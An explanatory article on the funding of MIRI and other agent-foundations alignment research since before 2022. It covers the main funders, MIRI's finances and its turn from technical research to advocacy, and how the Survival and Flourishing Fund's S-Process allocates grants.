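# How MIRI and other agent-foundations groups have been funded since 2022

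## What is agent-foundations research, and who paid for it before 2022?

Agent foundations is the theoretical branch of AI alignment research, which tries to make very capable AI systems act on the goals their developers intend. Its researchers use mathematics, logic and philosophy to work out what agents, goals and reasoning are, in the hope that this will help align systems far more capable than today's. For years its main center was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI began to cut back its technical research in late 2020 and has since turned to public advocacy, while smaller groups and independent researchers have continued the theoretical work. Both MIRI and the smaller groups have depended on a few funders.

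### An agent inside the world it reasons about

One of the field's central questions is how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. Textbook theories of rational choice don't address this. A chess program is separate from the game it plays. It has a complete list of legal moves, can represent every piece exactly, and isn't altered by anything that happens in the game. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that traditional models of rational action treat every agent this way, and they survey the problems that arise when the agent is part of its environment.

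A computer that runs the building it stands in can't hold a complete model of the building, because the model would have to include the computer and therefore the model itself. It has to use a simplified model instead. To compare two actions, the computer has to work out what would happen if it took each of them, but its choice is the output of a physical process inside the building that will only ever produce one of the two. Someone, or the computer itself, can also alter the computer's parts, and those parts can work against each other. An AI system able to rewrite its own code would face all of these difficulties. A developer who wants assurance that the rewritten system will keep its original goals can't get it from a theory in which agents never need to reason about themselves.

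A narrower question is how a reasoner with limited time should bet on a mathematical fact before anyone has proved it, which the field calls logical uncertainty. In an example from MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016), a reasoner that has seen enough digits of π should guess that 8 and 3 turn up equally often, even without a proof. Its bets should also be consistent, so that its probabilities for "this computation outputs a 3" and "this computation outputs a 7" add up to no more than one. In 2015 MIRI's researchers had one algorithm for each requirement, but the two seemed incompatible. Scott Garrabrant then found a single procedure that satisfies both, logical induction, whose probabilities behave like prices in a market that no trader can exploit. MIRI regarded it as possibly its most significant technical result, according to its *2016 in review* (2017).

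In empirical alignment research, researchers train a machine-learning model or take an existing one, change something, and measure how it then behaves. Each project costs more than a theoretical one because it needs computing as well as a salary. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report lists $35,000 for John Wentworth, an independent researcher, to build tools to test his "natural abstraction hypothesis" (roughly, that the world itself favours certain high-level concepts, so that different minds would settle on the same ones). It also lists up to $200,000 for salaries and computing at David Krueger's new deep-learning and alignment group at Cambridge, which had about two graphics processors per student. The line between theory and experiment is not sharp, since Wentworth proposed to test a theoretical claim empirically.

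### The funders

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025, was the largest institutional funder. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It investigates possible recipients and recommends grants, which Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, often pays. Open Philanthropy first recommended a grant to MIRI in 2016, despite what it described as strong reservations about the research.

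The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant recommendations, mostly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF asks several evaluators how much they value funding each applicant, and a procedure called the S-Process converts their answers into amounts. SFF publishes the donor, recipient, amount and purpose of each recommendation, though the donor may end up paying a different amount. Tallinn is the only donor named in the 2025 entries, while many of the 2026 entries name both him and Moskovitz.

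The Long-Term Future Fund, which is much smaller, belongs to Effective Altruism Funds, a group of funds that grew out of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Donors large and small pay in, and a few fund managers choose the grants. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, it spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021. MIRI received some of its money, but the fund mattered more as a funder of individuals. For example, it gave $60,000 to Adam Shimi, who had just finished a doctorate in theoretical computer science, to spend a year on alignment, partly on a formal account of what it means for a system to pursue a goal. The fund also applied to SFF, hoping to get $1 million to $1.5 million. The two funders shared some costs as well. If SFF gave money to Krueger's laboratory,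 the first $120,000 was to go back to the Long-Term Future Fund.

Individual donors supplied the rest, and holders of cryptocurrency gave some of the largest sums. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and an anonymous investor both gave to MIRI repeatedly, and the investor's gifts were larger. MIRI's income from individuals therefore rose and fell with cryptocurrency prices and the decisions of very few people. The technology investor Peter Thiel stopped supporting MIRI in 2015. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave $526,316 in 2013, $104,822 in 2014 and nothing comparable afterwards.

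Most of the grants were general support, which the recipient may spend on any of its work. In 2018, for example, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $1.4 million, of which $1.25 million was general support and $150,000 was only for a programme that paid people while they retrained for alignment research. Projects without charitable status need a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers grants for them. MIRI has been the fiscal sponsor of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future course of AI. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* records $50,000 for AI Impacts "via the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", and SFF's list also names MIRI as the "receiving charity" for AI Impacts in 2026. A total of all grants that name MIRI therefore includes money that MIRI only passed on.

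An organisation's reserves are the money it holds for future spending, and its runway is how long they would last at its current rate of spending. When Open Philanthropy examined MIRI in 2016, MIRI had between $2.4 million and $2.6 million in reserve and a budget of about $2 million a year, a runway of roughly fifteen months.

### MIRI's income to 2021

MIRI started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for several years it mainly wrote and spoke about the risks of AI. In 2013 it took its present name and made technical research its main focus. Its income averaged about $1 million a year over the five years before 2015, according to MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016).

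In the summer of 2015 MIRI tried a new kind of appeal, in which Soares (2015), then its executive director, told donors what each sum would buy. With $250,000 MIRI could continue its current operations, add one to three researchers and still have a twelve-month runway. With $500,000 it could expand to ten core researchers, and with $6 million it could start a second team on a different approach to alignment. The drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, the most MIRI had raised in one campaign, and a winter drive added $351,298 from 175 donors. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that was distributing $10 million from Elon Musk, also awarded MIRI $250,000 over three years specifically for the agent-foundations agenda.

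Earmarks of that kind were unusual. From 2017 MIRI also pursued newer lines of research that relied on programming and experiment, and it kept many of the results private. Its accounts divide spending into staff, programmes and office costs, but not between agent foundations and the newer work. MIRI's income is therefore an upper limit on what it spent on agent foundations.

The sums raised in the table come from MIRI's annual reviews, including *2017 in review* (2018) and *2018 in review* (2019), which also give the spending for 2017 and 2018. The spending figures for 2015 and 2016 come from Open Philanthropy.

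| Year | Raised | From Open Philanthropy | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1,584,109 | none directly | $1.65 million |
| 2016 | $2,285,200 | $500,000 | $1.8–2 million (projected) |
| 2017 | $5,849,500 | $1.25 million | just under $2.1 million |
| 2018 | just over $5.1 million | $1.4 million | just over $3.75 million |

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years but decided against it because of doubts about the research. MIRI's other large gift that year was $300,000 from Blake Borgeson, a computational biologist, and its autumn fundraiser raised $595,947, short of an initial target of $750,000. Open Philanthropy made another grant sooner than it had planned. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's annual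 budget.

The jump in 2017 came more from cryptocurrency, which made up about 42% of the year's contributions. An anonymous donor gave $1.01 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, and Buterin gave about $764,000. The year-end drive alone raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, 66% of it in cryptocurrency, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). MIRI raised nearly three times what it spent in 2017, and over the next year it used the surplus to recruit, raise some salaries and move to a larger office.

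The boom did not last. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) reports that the 2018 drive raised $951,817 from 348 donors, above its main target of $500,000, but that only about 6% of the money came from holders of cryptocurrency. The 2019 drive raised $601,120 against a target of $1 million. MIRI counted more than 259 donors to that drive, treating all the anonymous donors as one.

MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists possible reasons for the fall in donations without ranking them. Ether had fallen in price, and some donors had told MIRI that they were waiting for it to recover. MIRI was publishing less, and several donors objected to the secrecy or felt unable to judge the work. Changes to US tax law had altered the timing of gifts, and some past donors had moved from earning money for charity to working in the field themselves. MIRI also noted that one to four large donors a year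 tend to decide the size of a drive, and that in 2019 nobody had given more than $100,000. Large gifts account for three quarters of the fall between 2017 and 2019, since the 2017 drive comes to about $1.07 million without Buterin's gift, $367,575 from Christian Calderon and a $300,000 match from three professional poker players. The other reasons could explain the remaining quarter, nearly half a million dollars. MIRI began 2020 with reserves for 1.2 to 1.4 years and did not hold another fundraiser until December 2025, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

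It did not need one, because a few very large gifts followed. Open Philanthropy had already added to its support in February 2019 with a two-year grant, which it later raised to $2,652,500 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*). In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced another two-year grant, of $7,703,750. Together with the second half of the 2019 grant, this came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of the budgets MIRI predicted for 2020 and 2021. That implies budgets of around $7.3 million a year, about three and a half times what MIRI spent in 2017.

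Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to provide $1.46 million of the 2020 grant through a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, and other funders made up the sum, so MIRI's total did not change. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* gives the smaller figure of $6,243,750 because it leaves out Delo's share. In the same announcement MIRI reported $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on catastrophic risks. MIRI had expected $600,000 from the initiative and had counted that amount in its estimate of reserves.

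In 2021 MIRI again received cryptocurrency gifts, worth far more than those of 2017. The investor who had given $1.01 million in ether in 2017 gave 3,001 MKR, tokens that carry voting rights in MakerDAO, a project on the Ethereum network. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829, according to its *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). On 12 May 2021 Buterin gave 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159 at the time. The two gifts total almost $20 million, compared with about $14.6 million from Open Philanthropy's four general-support grants from 2016 to 2020.

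The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available only in 2025. During those years, MIRI's total reserves therefore included money it could not yet spend. This limit also guaranteed that MIRI would still have some money in 2025.

Smaller groups did not have MIRI's reserves when funding shrank at the end of 2022. The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried and his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had opened that February and announced that it would give away at least $100 million within the year, with AI safety among its priorities. Its staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees never received money the fund had promised, and others worried that the bankruptcy estate would reclaim what they already had. Theorists living on one-year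 grants now had fewer places to apply for the next one. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought far more public attention to AI and gave empirical researchers a widely used kind of system to study. MIRI wrote in a late 2024 status update that it had not needed to raise new funds because of the gifts it received in 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research plans. It also reported that its spending between 2019 and 2023 was lowest in 2022, at $5.4 million.

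## Why did MIRI cut back its technical research, and what did it live on until 2025?

MIRI cut its technical research in two steps. In December 2020 it scaled back the engineering-heavy programme it had begun in 2017, and at the end of June 2024 it parted ways with its agent-foundations researchers. It was not short of money either time. It had announced its largest grant from Open Philanthropy eight months before the first cut, and it began 2024 with enough reserves for about three years of spending.

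### The programme that failed

Most leading AI systems learn by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a neural network's numerical settings in small steps to improve its outputs. Developers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not design the resulting reasoning and find it hard to inspect. From 2017, MIRI looked for another way to build capable AI, so that people could follow its reasoning and set its goals with more confidence.

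In December 2019 MIRI described its progress as steady and its concrete results as disappointing. A year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and best-known researcher, had enough hope in it to keep putting their main effort there. Soares could not tell whether they had carried the idea out badly, picked too hard a problem, or started from a faulty theory.

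MIRI cut back its technical research partly because the work was moving too slowly. Soares thought the whole field was working to a deadline, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly any intellectual work that people do. He thought researchers should drop any line of research too slow to meet that deadline and look for a faster one. He was also pessimistic about most of the alternatives, including those popular outside MIRI, so MIRI gave up its main programme without having another to replace it. Some of the staff left, while others tried to rescue the work or turned to different experiments.

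Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, assessed the push five years later in the discussion under a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025). He thought it had been the right bet, an ambitious project with many people on it, but that it had produced essentially nothing. He rated the agent-foundations team much higher, as a clear success in its time.

In 2020 MIRI was still pursuing agent foundations. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) applies the cut only to the directions begun in 2017, and the public work that MIRI found most interesting that year was theoretical. Garrabrant had published "Cartesian frames", a way of describing agents that does not assume a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. In his account, the boundary depends on how one divides up the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had published "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of how to reason when the truth may not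 be among the hypotheses one can consider, as is always the case for an agent inside the world it reasons about.

MIRI's finances were comfortable at that point, and MIRI (2020) wrote in a summary for the forum LessWrong, "Our funding situation is good". In 2020 it had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from SFF and about $1.1 million from others. It had spent more than planned, mainly because it moved staff out of Berkeley and took other precautions during the pandemic. It forecast spending of between $6 million and $7.5 million for 2021, so it did not expect the change of direction to make it much smaller. It skipped its winter fundraiser because it already had strong support and wanted to settle its plans before asking for donations.

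### From research to advocacy

For the next two years MIRI mostly looked for a better plan. It kept supporting agent foundations and what remained of the 2017 programme on a smaller scale, and it debated strategy with other people in the field. The search did not go well, and Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he could not see a way out "through hard work alone". MIRI stopped its newsletter after July 2022 and resumed it in April 2024, according to its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

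MIRI changed its strategy during 2023. Malo Bourgon, who had moved from chief operating officer to chief executive that autumn, explained the change in a January 2024 strategy update. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, but had some new hope that governments might step in.

MIRI lost hope partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected. They took the models as a sign that somebody could build a catastrophically dangerous AI with few or no further advances in method. In the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about when AGI would arrive. Their median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one researcher who said 52. On that forecast, a theory that needed several decades to mature would come too late.

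MIRI's hope in governments came from the public's reaction to warnings from Yudkowsky and others. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless* in February 2023, and in March he published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The article was the most-viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic then signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In December Bourgon took part in a US Senate forum on AI, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI wrote that a year earlier it would not have predicted that much interest.

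MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until researchers understand far better how to control it. If governments would not agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. It thought such efforts were very unlikely to work, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. Research remained an objective, ranked below policy and communications.

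Yudkowsky and Soares had a further reason to give up alignment research. Both believe that humanity should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. If they are right, agent foundations would not be a priority for today's theorists even if governments agreed to a halt.

One MIRI staff member added a dissent to the strategy update, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research than to advocacy in the medium and long term. This person wanted MIRI to keep a substantial research effort and direct it to the needs of regulators, for instance by using its experience in agent foundations to build theoretical frameworks for safety standards. MIRI did part of this. In April 2024, in MIRI's first newsletter in 21 months, Stewart (2024) announced a technical governance team to research the technical means of regulating AI. The team had two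 members, and MIRI wanted five to eight by the end of the year. The communications staff was growing too. In May its manager, Gretta Duleba, published a strategy for persuading policymakers and the public that they urgently needed to shut down the development of the most advanced AI. The projects she had in mind included a website, an online reference work and a book.

### How the agent-foundations team left

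MIRI (2024) announced in its newsletter of 14 June 2024 that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent-foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI. As AI advanced, they had grown more and more pessimistic about this kind of work yielding significant results in time.

MIRI's leaders had considered keeping the researchers, either by giving the team a different focus or by making it an independent group with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor, funded by donations made specifically for it, as AI Impacts was. MIRI decided that parting ways made the most sense but did not explain what was wrong with the alternatives. It praised the team's work.

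Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, was among those who left. A little over a month later, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Much of his research time in the first half of 2024 had gone into the discussions that led to the decision, and later into applying for grants and jobs. He had not yet found funding and had opened a page on Patreon, where individuals could pay him monthly. He planned to continue the same research, mainly on when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that make it safe.

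Demski also complained that MIRI's highly secretive research had left him somewhat burned out. He thought secrecy slowed research considerably by cutting researchers off from feedback, though some of his colleagues disagreed. If he is right, MIRI was partly responsible for the slow progress that led Soares and Yudkowsky to lose hope. Soares had raised a similar possibility in 2020, when he listed mistakes in execution among the possible causes of the earlier failure.

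ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which summarises MIRI's tax filings, shows that Garrabrant received $179,782 in pay and $26,856 in other compensation in 2023. In 2024, when he was due to work only until June, he received $296,735 in pay and $222,834 in other compensation. Demski received $169,915 and $132,111 that year. Severance pay is the most likely explanation, though the summary does not break the sums down. If so, MIRI gave the departing researchers something to live on while they looked for grants.

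LessWrong commenters were divided over the decision. One asked why MIRI would want to halt AI to gain time but not even sponsor research that might use that time. MIRI's Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI still supported some alignment research and that he thought it good that agent foundations research existed, but that MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it themselves. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. They came to think the researchers would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and set their agenda without depending on people who did not believe in the work. A third pointed out that funders who disliked MIRI's politics might be more willing to pay for the research once it had left MIRI.

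### What MIRI lived on

US charities report their finances to the tax authority each year on Form 990, which is public. The table gives MIRI's figures in millions of dollars.

| Year | Donations | Total revenue | Expenses | Investment result | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.55 | 4.76 | 6.05 | +1.19 | 8.62 |
| 2020 | 7.63 | 7.84 | 7.72 | +1.01 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | 25.77 | 25.56 | 6.81 | +1.08 | 29.61 |
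| 2022 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 5.33 | −2.13 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | 1.20 | 1.86 | 6.88 | +1.57 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | 0.60 | 1.53 | 6.51 | +1.45 | 15.24 |
| 2025 (MIRI's projection) | | | about 7.1 | | about 10 |

Net assets are what an organisation owns minus what it owes, and MIRI's are close to what it calls its reserves. The investment result is an estimate from the filings. Revenue on Form 990 includes interest, dividends and profits on investments the charity has sold, but not gains on investments it still holds. In 2024, for example, MIRI's expenses exceeded its revenue by $4.97 million, but its net assets fell by only $4.42 million. The $0.56 million difference must be mostly gains on investments it still held. Adding the $0.89 million of investment income and profits on sales that MIRI counted as revenue gives an estimated investment result of $1.45 million.

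MIRI received $25.8 million in donations in 2021, almost $20 million of it from the anonymous investor and Buterin. The payment MIRI expected from Open Philanthropy that year would account for most of the rest. In 2022 donations totaled $1.6 million, about a third of what Open Philanthropy alone had been providing, so Open Philanthropy's support at the old scale had ended. Donations fell again in each of the next two years.

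MIRI therefore lived mainly on its savings. From 2022 to 2024 it spent $18.7 million and received $3.4 million in donations. Investments added only about $0.9 million, because the gains in 2023 and 2024 only slightly exceeded the loss in 2022. Nearly all of the remaining $14.4 million, or 77% of the spending, came from money MIRI held at the end of 2021.

The filings closely match what MIRI has told donors, which is that its yearly expenses from 2019 to 2024 were between $5.4 million and $7.7 million, with the high in 2020, when its team was largest, and the low in 2022. The $2.4 million fall between those two years overstates the cut in staff, because salaries fell by less than $0.6 million, from $4.1 million to $3.5 million. The rest came from other costs, which the pandemic had inflated in 2020.

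By 2023 MIRI's salaries were back at $4.1 million. Two thirds of the rise came from Yudkowsky's pay, which went from $188,233 to $573,477, so it did not reflect a return to the old number of staff. Salaries reached $4.3 million in 2024, when MIRI was hiring for its new teams and probably also paying severance.

MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), its filing for 2024, lists $3.25 million for research and $1.76 million for outreach, which leaves about $1.5 million for administration and fundraising. A year after the pivot, MIRI was still spending nearly twice as much on research as on outreach, but the research had changed. MIRI describes it as technical research in support of AI governance, and the three papers it names are about testing AI systems and verifying international agreements. Some of the $3.25 million also paid for theory, because the agent-foundations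 team was on the payroll until June 2024, but the filing does not list that amount separately.

MIRI planned a fundraiser for the end of 2024, which would have been its first since 2019, but called it off. In its status update that December, MIRI explained that it expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. Earlier in the year, it had expected to have less than two years' worth by then. MIRI attributed the improvement to spending less than expected and to good returns on its reserves, most of which were in American and foreign stocks and bonds.

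Without the investment gains, MIRI would have ended 2024 with $13.8 million, about two years of spending at the $6.5 million to $7 million it planned for 2025. The saving on expenses, however, looks doubtful in hindsight. MIRI projected in December that it would spend $5.6 million in 2024, and the filing shows $6.5 million. Its liabilities also rose, from $0.2 million to $1.25 million. Costs that MIRI recorded in 2024 but had not paid by the end of the year would explain both the higher expenses and the higher liabilities, and severance may be among them. Even so, its net assets came within $0.8 million of the projection.

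### The two-year target

MIRI tries to keep at least two years of spending in reserve so that it can hire people and begin long projects without raising the money first. It based its December 2025 fundraiser on this target. MIRI (2025) expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year and to have $10 million left at the end of it. Its middle estimate for the 2026 budget was $8 million, so a two-year reserve would be $16 million, and it set out to raise the missing $6 million. SFF had promised to match the first $1.6 million of donations, which left $4.4 million for donors to give.

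The target depended on how much MIRI planned to grow. If MIRI had planned to keep spending $7.1 million a year, two years would have cost $14.2 million, leaving a gap of $4.2 million. MIRI thought its expenses could pass $10 million a year if it grew quickly. Two years at $10 million would cost $20 million, leaving a gap of $10 million, which equals the higher "stretch" target that MIRI announced alongside the main one. The drive raised $3.4 million, including SFF's money.

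A reserve of $10 million would last fifteen months at $8 million a year, about the same runway MIRI had when Open Philanthropy examined it in 2016. But MIRI was now about four times as large as in 2016 and did different work. Its 2026 budget allocates $3.2 million to outreach, $2.6 million to operations and $2.3 million to research, mostly on governance. MIRI still supported a small amount of its own technical alignment research, but did not say how much it cost.

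The $10 million figure also gives a rough idea of MIRI's income in 2025. MIRI began the year with $15.2 million and expected to spend $7.1 million, which would leave $8.1 million, so donations and investments must have supplied nearly $2 million before the fundraiser. The book planned in 2024, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in 2025 and became a bestseller, but it had cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it brought in.

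### Did a shortage of money end the research?

The timing is evidence against a shortage of money as the cause. MIRI announced the failure of its 2017 programme at the end of a year in which it had received more than $6 million and kept up its spending. Five months later it received the largest donation in its history, but it did not change course. In 2022 it had more money than ever before but spent less than in any other year between 2019 and 2024. Its net assets at the end of 2021 would have covered nearly four more years of spending at the 2020 level, into late 2025, without further donations.

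The anonymous donor's limit of $2.5 million a year would not have stopped MIRI from continuing to spend at its 2020 level. If MIRI used the whole allowance for 2021, about $13.1 million of the gift was still restricted at the end of that year, and MIRI had about $16.5 million free to spend. That would have lasted until early 2025, when the rest of the gift became available.

The agent-foundations team was also cheap compared with what MIRI was spending elsewhere. Garrabrant's pay and benefits came to about $207,000 in 2023, or 3% of MIRI's expenses. MIRI does not give the team's size, so its full cost is unknown, but MIRI was recruiting for two other teams in the same months it decided to part with this one. This fits Sabien's account of how MIRI allocates money, in which its leaders ask whether a project is worth doing and, if it is, how to find the money for it. By 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky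 no longer thought agent foundations was worth doing at MIRI.

Limited funds may have contributed to the decision. In the first half of 2024, while MIRI was discussing the team's future, it expected its reserves to drop below two years' spending by the end of the year. No funder had replaced Open Philanthropy, and MIRI could not count on another gift like those of 2021. According to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, only ten of its 4,488 donors since its founding had ever given $500,000 or more. Two of the ten, Thiel and McCaleb, had stopped giving on that scale years before. Employing a theorist therefore left MIRI less money for governance researchers and writers, unless it shortened its runway. With another $20 million MIRI might have kept the team, though it had not expanded the research when it last received such a sum.

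In December 2024 MIRI wrote that it did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research would also pay for communications and policy. The change of strategy had created that doubt, so it is weak evidence that money prompted the change. A charity worried mainly about its income would have had reason to keep doing the work its donors had already paid for. MIRI did see a possible financial advantage in the new strategy, since the case for it was simpler and less technical and more people had heard of the danger. But it raised this point eleven months after announcing the strategy, as a guess about what donors might do, and there is no sign that it influenced the decision in 2023.

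Fiscal sponsorship would have let the agent-foundations researchers stay at MIRI, paid for by other donors, at little cost to MIRI's reserves. MIRI turned the idea down, so saving its own money cannot have been the whole reason they left. Its leaders may have thought that too few donors would pay, or may not have wanted to run a research group they no longer believed in. Demski's search for grants in the following months suggests that the money would not have been easy to find with or without MIRI's sponsorship.

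## How does the Survival and Flourishing Fund decide who gets money?

A theorist who leaves MIRI to work independently needs a fiscal sponsor before applying to SFF, because SFF does not recommend money to individuals without one. Speculators, the first people to act on an application, can approve a small early grant. Recommenders then compare the applicants over several months. The Funder, whose money it is, makes the final decision. In 2024 and 2025 Jaan Tallinn was the only Funder.

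### Speculation Grants

Anyone who submits an application is automatically considered for a Speculation Grant. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators, who have their own budgets. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) guarantees consideration only to applications that have a Speculation Grant. Recommenders can add an application without one but rarely do, and SFF reports that over 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had one. Speculators have until two weeks after the application deadline to approve a grant, and later approvals count for the next round.

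A Speculation Grant is an advance on the final recommendation. If the Recommenders later settle on a larger sum, the applicant gets the difference, and if they settle on a smaller one, the applicant keeps the advance and gets nothing more. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety received a Speculation Grant of $433,911, and the Recommenders later settled on $289,000. Such cases cost Tallinn $0.59 million that year beyond what the round recommended.

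### How the S-Process divides the money

Tallinn developed the S-Process with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, and Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the S stands for "simulation" because participants use an app that simulates how the money would flow.

Recommenders have to skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, and they choose which ones to study closely. For each applicant, a Recommender enters a marginal utility function, a curve that gives the value of one more dollar at each level of funding. The curve normally slopes downward because a group spends its first dollars on whatever it needs most.

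In 2021 a Recommender drew the curve by entering the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the line between them should bend. By default the line was straight. With a straight line, if a Recommender believed a group could use up to $1 million, its 500,000th dollar was worth half as much as its first, but if the group could use only $500,000, that dollar was worth nothing. Applicants therefore did better if they could make a credible case for spending a lot.

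Tallinn also enters curves, but his show how much he values letting each Recommender direct another dollar. These curves determine how much money each Recommender controls. The app then has the Recommenders take turns giving a small sum, $1,000 in 2021, to whichever applicant they value most at that point. An applicant's value to each Recommender falls as the others give it money, so nobody keeps funding a project that already has enough. The participants argue about the results in a series of meetings and revise their numbers until the last meeting ends.

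This invented example shows how the procedure affects an applicant that Recommenders disagree about. Tallinn lets two Recommenders, Anna and Ben, direct $100,000 each, and a theory group, a policy group and a training course apply. The table shows how much each Recommender values each dollar of an applicant's first $50,000 and each dollar of its next $50,000.

| | Theory group | Policy group | Training course |
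|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9, then 8 | 4, then 3 | 4, then 3 |
| Ben | 0, then 0 | 8, then 7 | 9, then 7 |
| Average | 4.5, then 4 | 6, then 5 | 6.5, then 5 |

Anna and Ben take turns giving away $50,000 at a time. Anna gives both of her grants to the theory group. Ben gives his first to the course and his second to the policy group, because he values the policy group's first $50,000 at 8 and the course's second at 7. The theory group ends up with $100,000, even though Ben thinks it is worthless, and the other two get $50,000 each. If Tallinn had instead spent the $200,000 according to the average scores, the course and the policy group would have received $100,000 each and the theory group nothing.

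Ben can stop the grant only by changing Anna's mind. Tallinn has more power over it. He could halve it by letting Anna direct only $50,000, and he can also change the amounts at the end or make grants that the S-Process did not endorse.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the system is meant to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, and that its recommendations do not represent the group's average opinion. In 2025 SFF also simulated an extra participant, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", by averaging everyone's curves. This participant accounted for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended.

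The design suits agent foundations because a theorist has to persuade only one Recommender whom Tallinn trusts, even if the others share the doubts Open Philanthropy had about MIRI's research in 2016. It also means that a bad project can get funded because one Recommender is mistakenly enthusiastic about it. Recommenders who object strongly can publicly disendorse a recommendation, and in 2025 they did so for two recipients, neither of them an agent-foundations group.

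A Recommender could try to exploit the process by entering a low value for a project that someone else is likely to fund, to save money for other favourites. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026), who has taken part in four SFF rounds, concedes that participants can game the S-Process to some extent but thinks others would notice.

### Tracks

SFF has divided its Recommenders into three tracks since at least 2024 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). In 2025 the Main Track had six Recommenders, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks had three each. The Freedom Track focuses on ways to avoid concentrations of authority and to use AI to strengthen freedom, while the Fairness Track focuses on ways to use AI to empower the disempowered. Applicants can flag their application for either or both of these two tracks, but the Recommenders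 in every track can fund any eligible application.

Readers can now infer little about a recipient's work from the track that funded it. SFF had estimated that the Freedom Track would direct between $2 million and $4 million in 2025, but it directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the Main Track's $14.97 million. Applications flagged for freedom received only $11.82 million from all the Recommenders, so at least $2.17 million from the Freedom Track must have gone to projects that had not asked to be considered for it.

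### Matching Pledges

SFF introduced Matching Pledges in 2025. An applicant can ask to receive part or all of its recommendation as a pledge, which Tallinn pays only as the applicant raises money from other donors. The applicant chooses a deadline and a matching rate, from 0.25x (25 cents from Tallinn for each outside dollar) to 4x (four dollars). The Centre for the Governance of AI chose 0.25x and had to raise $2,784,000 to claim its whole pledge of $696,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose 3x and had to raise $90,000 to claim $270,000.

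An applicant that falls short still receives the matching money for what it raised, provided this comes to at least $10,000 in a quarter. Pledges made up $9.71 million, or 28%, of the 2025 recommendations, so the published total was well above what Tallinn was certain to pay.

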